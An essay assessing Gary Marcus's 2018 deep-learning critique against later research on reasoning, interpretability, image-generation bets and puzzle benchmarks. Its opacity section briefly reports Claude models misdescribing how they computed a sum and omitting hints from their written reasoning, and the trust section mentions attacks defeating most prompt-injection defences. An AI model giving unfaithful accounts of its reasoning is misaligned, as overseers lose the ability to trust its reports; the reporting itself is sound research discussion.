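SQuAD mostly tests whether a system can find an answer, so it is a weak test of inference. Marcus's own proposals are more relevant. One was the eighth-grade science exam, some of whose questions require reasoning beyond any stated fact. The best system in a 2016 contest scored about 59%, but in 2019 Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on transformers, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and others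 acknowledged that systems had also passed 90% on Levesque's pronoun puzzles by 2019, though they did not regard this as proof of common sense.

Language models took longer to get better at combining facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Even when GPT-3 answered both component questions correctly, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower for larger versions. The gap narrowed when the researchers had the model write out and answer the intermediate question first, and reasoning models now routinely write out such steps.

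Language models still had difficulty with long books in 2024. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models entire recent novels, along with pairs of claims about each novel, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in 56% of the pairs, compared with 97% for people who had read the books. That result is now two years old, and the novels are far longer than the passages that systems failed on in 2018.

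Researchers soon gave models harder work than answering questions. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web, combines what it finds and writes a report. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus conceded that his 2022 essay hadn't anticipated how well such a system might work, but pointed out that a much-praised report on tariffs had apparently contained invented numbers. Invented numbers are a good reason to distrust a system, but they don't show that it can only find answers already stated in a text. The fourth claim was true when Marcus made it but is now false.

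### Opacity

A programmer can give a variable a name like "last_character_typed", but Marcus complained that the parts of a network have only locations, such as the *i*th node in layer *j*. Those locations do little to help a doctor understand why a network suggested a diagnosis.

Researchers have since found ways to label some of what is inside a network. Most units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate a layer's activations into a much larger set of "features". The autoencoder learns to rebuild the original activations from these features, with a penalty for using more than a few at a time. As a result, many features come to stand for one recognisable thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. One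 of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, Claude began describing itself as the bridge.

Features can also help explain an answer. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

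They also asked it to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave a misleading explanation, describing the school method of carrying the one. The steps that reasoning models write out can also leave out what influenced the answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers put hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.

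Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and the method captured only part of the computation. A team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, reporting in March 2025 that a much simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests.

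Interpretability methods can therefore explain parts of some short answers, but only after the fact and with a lot of effort. They can't fully explain a diagnosis to a patient, or show that nothing else influenced the answer. Marcus's claim about opacity still holds for his own examples. He added that opacity might not matter in the long run if systems were robust enough, so its importance depends partly on his ninth point, about trust.

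### Prior knowledge and causation

Marcus wrote that deep learning researchers preferred networks to learn everything from their training data, even when people already knew the answer. For example, one team had trained a network to predict from images whether towers of blocks would fall, without building in any physics. The network learned a rough approximation of Newton's laws. Marcus also saw no way to apply deep learning to everyday problems for which nobody had prepared a dataset, such as how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. "As far as I know, nobody has even tried," Marcus wrote of questions like the one about the shirt. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus in December 2018, Marcus added that deep learning had no obvious way of taking in basic facts such as "dogs have noses".

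Predicting enormous amounts of text turned out to be a way to do this. Current LLMs give sensible answers to all these questions and to many variations that Marcus never published. It would be wrong to claim in 2026 that deep learning has "little to offer" on common sense.

Marcus had a better point about putting a known law or fact into a network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between bodies, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues altered a model's weights to change a single fact, such as who somebody's father is. The model often failed to update facts that follow from it, such as who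 that person's siblings are. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Deep learning has partly overcome this limitation, since developers can now add knowledge in plain English, but they still can't reliably write it into the weights.

The limitation on causation has also been partly overcome. Marcus observed that a network could easily learn that children's height correlates with their vocabulary size, but not that growing up causes both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl was arguing more generally at the time that human-level AI could not come from systems that learn without a model of causes, as Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) recounts. LLMs can explain the vocabulary example, since people have often written about similar cases. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify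 which of two named variables causes the other in 97% of cases in a standard test. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced familiar names with letters and asked 17 models what followed from a list of correlations between the letters. The models did little better than guessing. Those models are old, and the word "inherently" in Marcus's heading makes it unclear exactly what he was claiming, but the two results suggest that LLMs had learned a great deal about particular causes and much less about how to discover new ones.

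### A changing world

Marcus expected deep learning to do worse in politics and markets, which keep changing, than in Go, which has had the same rules for centuries. He gave Google Flu Trends as a warning. It estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, and its estimates were good at first, but in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the official figure for doctor visits. It is an odd example because Google Flu Trends was a simple statistical model with 45 search terms and no neural network, and the problem affects anything that learns from the past.

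LLMs have a version of this limitation, because their weights stop changing when training ends. *Mind the Gap* (2021), by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, tested language models on text from after their training period. The later the text, the worse the models predicted it, and making them bigger did not solve the problem. It can also be unclear when a model's knowledge ends. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues reported in *Dated Data* (2024) that a model's effective cutoff for a given source was often earlier than the one its developers announced, partly because recent copies of the web contain many old pages.

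The usual remedy is retrieval. Ordinary software searches the web or a database for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. The model can then give yesterday's football results even though its weights haven't been updated. Marcus (2024), in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, counted retrieval as a symbolic technique of the kind he had urged. This is partly right, because a database is conventional software, but many retrieval systems use neural networks to decide which passages are relevant.

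Retrieved documents can mislead a model. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six LLMs documents in which they had altered facts such as drug doses and Olympic records. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the altered figure was very implausible. Some reliance on the documents is unavoidable, because a model that always answered from memory would gain nothing from retrieval.

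Retrieval also fixes only outdated facts. If a country elects a new president, the model can find the name in a news article. But when people begin to search for flu symptoms for different reasons, or traders change how they react to interest rates, the relationship the model learned has changed, and there may be no article about it yet. Somebody has to notice, collect new data and retrain the model. Marcus was thinking mainly of cases like these, and for them little has changed since 2018. The limitation is partly overcome because outdated facts are now much easier to deal with.

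### Trust and engineering

The ninth point is that networks get most cases right but are easy to fool. Researchers had already made networks mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator. Later in 2018 Marcus cited new work in which a network took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. People now fool LLMs with words. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompts designed to make models misbehave, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In November 2026 Marcus was still complaining that AI systems follow instructions poorly. LLMs also still make up facts, so this limitation stands, although the phrase "often cannot be fully trusted" is broad enough to apply to most people too.

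The last point, that deep learning is difficult to engineer with, drew on complaints from inside the industry. A team at Google had called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt" because it is quick to build a system that works but hard to keep it working. Léon Bottou had contrasted machine learning with building aircraft engines, where engineers combine parts whose performance they can guarantee. Peter Norvig, also of Google, said that machine learning lacked the "debuggability" of ordinary programming.

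Deep learning is now much easier to start using. In 2018 a company that wanted to sort customers' complaints by topic had to collect thousands of labelled examples and hire someone to train a network. Today an employee can write a paragraph of instructions for an LLM and have a usable system the same afternoon.

Keeping it working is harder. Melanie Sclar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and saw one model's accuracy vary by as much as 76 percentage points. Accuracy can also fall when the model changes, even if a developer, or the complaint-sorting employee, leaves the prompt alone. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The March version told prime numbers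 from composite ones with 84% accuracy and the June version with 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to a request to think step by step.

The companies that make the models struggle with this too. In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its tests had failed to catch what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A crash in ordinary software is obvious, but an LLM with a fault may keep producing fluent answers that are slightly worse.

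Some of this difficulty is fixable. Developers had long found that an LLM could give different answers to the same prompt even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Horace He, at the company Thinking Machines Lab, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests slightly changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. He then rewrote the relevant operations and got 1,000 identical answers, though this consistency doesn't ensure that an answer is correct.

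The most effective workaround is to have the model write ordinary code. Marcus wrote in Nautilus that nobody would build a web browser by training a network on records of keystrokes and the resulting screens. That is still true, but developers might well ask an LLM to write the browser's code, which engineers can then read, test and repair. The browser would have the qualities that Norvig wanted, even though the LLM that wrote it would not. Marcus's main complaint, the lack of guarantees, still holds.

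### How researchers replied

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, responded to the paper within two days. In the first of at least ten tweets, reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, Dietterich called it a "disappointing article" that barely addressed deep learning's achievements, such as translation. In later tweets, according to Synced, Dietterich argued that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then writes the translation. Dietterich said this "works better than anything GOFAI ever produced" (GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", means symbolic AI). Dietterich described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still discovering.

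LeCun called Dietterich "exactly right", suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the paper had "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. In supervised learning, people label every training example, such as by marking photographs "cat" or "dog". Some Reddit users objected that Marcus had ignored recent methods that learn from only a few examples.

Other responses were more sympathetic. *All problems are not solved*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, welcomed the paper as a corrective to the idea that deep learning could solve everything. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) accepted many of the concerns and proposed its own theory of intelligence as the solution. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, Tsimenidis (2020) worried that early success was drawing researchers towards easy applications and away from fixing deep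 learning's weaknesses.

LeCun's charge of confusion was unfair, because Marcus had a section on unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, and described training a system to predict the next frame of a video. But Marcus expected little from this, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". That was the paper's worst misjudgement, because LLMs overcame the fourth limitation and much of the sixth by learning to predict the next token instead of the next frame. Dietterich's point about representations has also held up well, since researchers have now found some of them. But neither LeCun nor Dietterich had much of an answer to the complaints about opacity and trust.

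The argument resumed in late 2018, when Dietterich pointed out that nobody had proved any formal limits on what deep learning could do. In Nautilus, Marcus called this technically correct but replied that there was plenty of suggestive evidence of such limits, including weak reasoning and poor reading comprehension. Both have improved greatly since, so Dietterich's caution was justified. Marcus also denied hating deep learning and rejected LeCun's suggestion that only people who build algorithms should criticise them.

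Marcus has not retreated much from the list. In 2020 Marcus restated its findings, calling deep learning techniques "data hungry, shallow, brittle, and limited in their ability to generalize". In 2024 and 2025 Marcus published report cards on the 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", rather than on the ten points, and marked most of the essay's claims "still true". The problems described in the essay, which include stupid errors and untrustworthy answers, overlap with much of the 2018 list. Marcus wrote in the 2024 report card that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had solved none of them.

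According to Mind Matters (2024), Marcus distinguished in December 2024 between solving a published example and solving the class of errors it represents. He said LLMs could now handle the examples that he and Davis had published in 2020, presumably because those examples were in the training data, but that no area of weakness had been "remotely robustly solved". The distinction is reasonable, and the Atari results show why it matters. But it also makes the critique very hard to refute, because there is always another example to try, and Marcus doesn't specify how few failures would count as a robust solution. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), the writer Benjamin Todd argued that reasoning models, which are still based on LLMs, were much better at the tasks Marcus was citing because they could check their work.

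By mid-2025 Marcus was putting less weight on the ten separate points. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, he described failure outside the training distribution as the central motivation of the 2018 paper and argued that the newest reasoning models still failed in this way.

### The verdicts

| 2018 claim | Marcus's example | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hungry | Learning "schmister" from a definition | Training takes trillions of tokens, but a trained model can learn a word from one sentence | Partly overcome |
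| Limited transfer | Breakout with the paddle moved | LLMs learn many new tasks from a prompt; narrowly trained agents are still fragile | Partly overcome |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | A clause about a teenager inside another clause | Networks learn sentence structure but can fail at unfamiliar lengths | Partly overcome |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Who is leaving whom | LLMs routinely draw conclusions that the text doesn't state | Refuted |
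| Not transparent enough | Medical diagnoses and financial trades | Researchers can partly explain some short answers | Standing |
| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Falling towers; a rope in bicycle spokes | LLMs have broad everyday knowledge, but adding a law or fact to the weights is unreliable | Partly overcome |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Height and vocabulary | LLMs know many causes; evidence that they can discover new ones is weaker | Partly overcome |
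| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends | Retrieval supplies new facts but doesn't repair outdated relationships | Partly overcome |
| Answers often cannot be fully trusted | A turtle mistaken for a rifle | Models still invent facts, and attackers still fool them | Standing |
| Difficult to engineer with | Aircraft engines built from guaranteed parts | Building a first version is easy; guaranteeing its behaviour is not | Standing |

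The tally is one refuted, six partly overcome and three standing.

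## Did the language-model failures that critics listed persist?

Most of the individual failures did not persist. Later models correctly answered nearly all of the best-known examples, usually within about three years. But critics kept finding new failures of the same kinds, and some kinds, such as errors in pictures of objects with unusual parts, lasted longer. Hardly anyone measured how often the failures happened, so both sides could claim to be right.

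### Winograd schemas

Levesque named his pronoun puzzles after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine which group "they" refers to, so when Levesque proposed the test in 2010, it seemed that a program would need some common sense to pass.

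*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes rules meant to block shortcuts. They excluded a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant, and one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Testers used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick like always picking the nearest noun would be right half the time. People answer about 95% of the questions correctly.

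Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Most of the other programs relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Using transformers, Kocijan reached 72.5% on the main set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, now accept he was right. Other researchers found that word associations alone were enough to answer 37 of the 273 puzzles. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the word "repaired" appears with roofs more often than with trees. Scores also fell significantly when researchers corrected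 for lax marking, flaws in the puzzles and possible leaks from training data.

These are good reasons not to equate the test with common sense. Still, the critics had set the rules and the pass mark years in advance, and had expected the test to be hard to game. Passing it must be some evidence for a system if failing it was evidence against one. By 2022 Davis expected GPT-3 to do well on Winograd schemas, and left them out of *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a collection of the model's mistakes (Davis, 2022).

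### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages to continue. When a passage described four plates with one cookie each, GPT-2 gave the total as 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It could often name the language of someone who grew up in a famous city, such as Athens, but it continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

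GPT-3 followed within months. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a user retried Marcus's examples and reported that GPT-3 handled all of them well, but the user had first told the model that it was answering as Stephen Hawking, who would reply "clearly and correctly". This framing could make a large difference because GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation isn't always a correct answer.

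*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) listed new failures in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning and in keeping track of objects, along with non sequiturs. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 called the mixture safe when a longer prompt asked whether it was dangerous, but they objected that users have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about a product, but the effect of wording also means that one bad answer doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant information.

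They released all their results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 tests, which covered about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings. By their own marking, GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, handled reasonably. The results showed that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but not how often.

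### Alexander against Marcus

The blogger Scott Alexander made these lists famous in June 2022. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds at it, and the sceptics move on to something slightly harder. He retried old failures on the latest GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar example of his own in each case, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's to the training data.

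The table follows four of the prompts. The answers from GPT-4 come from a test in 2023.

| Prompt, shortened | Original failure | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four plates, one cookie on each: how many cookies? | GPT-2: 24 | GPT-3 in 2022: four |
| "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent..." | GPT-2: Creole | GPT-3 in 2022: Greek |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | GPT-3 in 2020: "I have a lot of clothes" | GPT-3 in 2022: at the dry cleaner's |
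| Don't buy Jack a top. He has one. He will... | GPT-3 in 2020: "get a top" | GPT-3 in 2022: "like a bottom"; GPT-4: a correct answer |

The last of these came from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis, and the intended answer was that Jack would make the buyer take the top back. In 2020 Marcus and Davis wrote that AI still could not solve it after nearly 50 years, but AI solved it less than three years later.

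Marcus replied to Alexander within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, arguing that it matters whether the general problems recur, not whether the exact strings of words still cause errors. He granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change" because, in his view, they still had no internal model of the world. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically a larger GPT-3, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to it, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

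Davis then noticed that Alexander, by retesting only old failures, could have detected improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran 80 prompts, including those that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. GPT-2 had failed the problem about frogs on a log. GPT-3's answer to it was seven in 2020, which was correct, but five in the rerun.

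This was a much better test than Alexander's, though still imperfect. The critics marked the answers themselves, and some of the marks are debatable. For example, they failed GPT-3 for writing that a paper napkin used to stir lemonade "fell apart and got all over my shirt", which seems plausible. They also noted that the errors had become subtler and the bizarre answers rarer, which a count of successes and failures doesn't capture.

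Alexander turned down the bet because he, too, expected them to find many failures. He questioned whether failures in a small network were good evidence about a large one. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. The human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, an estimate that Alexander himself called irresponsible. If performance improved with each increase in size, he saw no reason to be sure the improvement would stop short of human level.

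Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He argued that young children aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, but do the same things less well. One child and a handful of questions can't establish much, and a child and a network might make similar mistakes for different reasons. But the comparison weakens the argument that silly answers prove GPT-3 has no model of the world, because the same argument would apply to five-year-olds.

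In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had called the failures evidence, never proof. He also thought that human mistakes don't excuse a machine's, since nobody should get credit for building an AI that is as bad at arithmetic as people are. He accepted two of the five forecasts Alexander had offered in place of the bet.

### GPT-4 and after

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's essay. Commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on those prompts. The poster reworded a couple, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another commenter pointed out that the essays on the web contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones.

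Marcus was unmoved and wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that the model was better in quantity but not in quality. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data, which left outsiders unable to explain the model's successes or predict its failures. He was right, and the lack of disclosure made the 15 correct answers weaker evidence of improvement.

Benjamin Todd revived Alexander's argument in February 2025, after Marcus had published some new failures. ChatGPT had left states out of a table of all the US states, for example. Todd noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd put the questions to o1, a reasoning model, which listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes that Marcus had found. (The retest wasn't exact. Marcus had asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces,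 and Todd, running out of patience, used the states.)

Todd's retest shows that people who claim "AI" can't do something have to specify which model they mean, preferably a current one. The retest is weaker evidence about scaling. OpenAI had given o1 a great deal of extra reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that more text and parameters would have been enough.

### The image bet

Alexander's bet with one of his readers had clearer terms than his dispute with Marcus. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. It usually included the right things but combined them wrongly, so that an astronaut would wear the lipstick meant for a fox. Alexander expected newer models to fix this within months. A reader called Vitor thought it would take a real model of the world, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on these five pictures:

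- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one try was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

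That September, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right, although it refused to draw people and he had to ask for robots instead. Many readers disagreed. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten of its evaluators to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The evaluators split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

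| Date | Model | Pictures right, out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, revised to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

ChatGPT 4o drew all five correctly at the first attempt. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which now seemed to him to have got some details right by luck. He also reported that ChatGPT couldn't get everything right when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and with a key-carrying raven on its shoulder. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't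 prove the comparison was apt.

### Do five pictures settle it?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his claim that AI had mastered compositionality in images. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

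Marcus was right that "mastered" was too strong, as Alexander's own fox example shows. But training on the published prompts can't fully explain ChatGPT's successes. Marcus mentions that it also got right a prompt outside the five, about a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. Publicity doesn't guarantee a fix either. "Horse rides astronaut" had been Marcus's most famous prompt since 2022, yet Google's newer Imagen 4 failed all four times when he tried it for *Image generation* in June 2025.

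Davis has done the most careful follow-up. Marcus and Davis recall in *Don't ride this bike* (2024) that by late 2022 DALL-E 2 was confusing objects and their properties less often, but could almost never follow instructions about the parts of an object. In November 2024, Davis gave ChatGPT 17 such prompts, allowing three tries at each and telling it what was wrong after each failure, and it failed on 11. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that when he repeated the prompts in July 2025, it failed on four. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears, but it still couldn't draw a bicycle without wheels because it kept getting the chain wrong. It also failed a new request for a bicycle with both pedals showing.

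A kind of failure that had persisted through several models fell by more than half in eight months, though it didn't disappear. There is less evidence about the newest image models. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher tested one of them on a single picture. It removed a leg from a spider, which earlier models had not managed, but it removed the wrong leg.

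### What a failure shows

A correct answer to an old prompt refutes only the claim that such models will never answer that prompt correctly, and few critics claim that. Marcus's claim is about kinds of failure. But testers can find failures in a very good model as well as in a very bad one. A tester who tries 300 prompts in a day will collect about 150 failures from a model that is wrong half the time and about 15 from one that is wrong 5% of the time, and 15 examples are enough for an essay. The bet that Marcus offered on GPT-4 could not have distinguished between these two models.

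Training on published examples can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. A model may pass an old prompt because its developers fixed its response to that prompt and nothing else. Critics therefore have to write new prompts, and they naturally publish the ones the model fails. Each new list then makes it seem that nothing has changed, even if the failures took ten times as long to find.

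Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, instead treats the lists as tests of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if a later model passes, because a machine can match people by working in another way. This argument supports using the lists to study human psychology, but not to predict what networks would be unable to do.

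To make a claim about a kind of failure refutable, a critic would have to state in advance how to write the prompts, which model will be tested and with what tools, how well people do on the same prompts, and what failure rate would count as success. The prompts would have to be new, and someone other than the critic or the developer should mark the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. A few hundred prompts could be enough. A model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent prompts right (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

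The Winograd challenge came close to this standard, with written rules and a human score to match. It fell short mainly because its puzzles were public and covered too little of common sense. Davis wrote 60 more puzzles in 2015 and had still not published them in 2022. The later disputes lacked a reserve of unpublished questions like this. One of Alexander's forecasts was that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. It also came with a possible test, which was whether the model could beat a ten-year-old at such questions.

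Marcus once said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. But developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them, so they may never build the system he described.

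## Did reasoning models run into the limit the critics described?

Yes, reasoning models ran into it on long puzzles that they had to work through without tools, and newer models still did in 2026. But AI systems built on LLMs have found proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. The limit therefore seems to be on carrying out many steps without a mistake, and it has not kept models from reasoning about hard problems.

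### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It used puzzles because each one could be made larger without changing its rules, and a program could check every move.

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
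- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, without ever moving backwards.
- River Crossing: actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

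The researchers compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without long written reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning versions on small puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

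| Puzzle | Moves needed at size n | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs almost every time. DeepSeek-R1 solved it with eight discs in 18% of tries and failed with nine. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limits.

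Shojaee and colleagues then put a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but accuracy did not improve.

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" because even reasoning models still failed to reason reliably beyond their training examples. He found it "truly embarrassing" that they couldn't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi when code for it is freely available on the web. Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and first-year students write programs that solve it. Claude got fewer than 80% of seven-disc puzzles right and almost none with eight. Marcus also quoted Mirzadeh's point that the models did no better when given the algorithm. He admitted that many people also fail with eight discs, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that limited memory doesn't excuse an LLM,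 which has gigabytes of it.

### Why eight discs are hard to write out

To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^n − 1. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255.

A single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

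| Discs | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |

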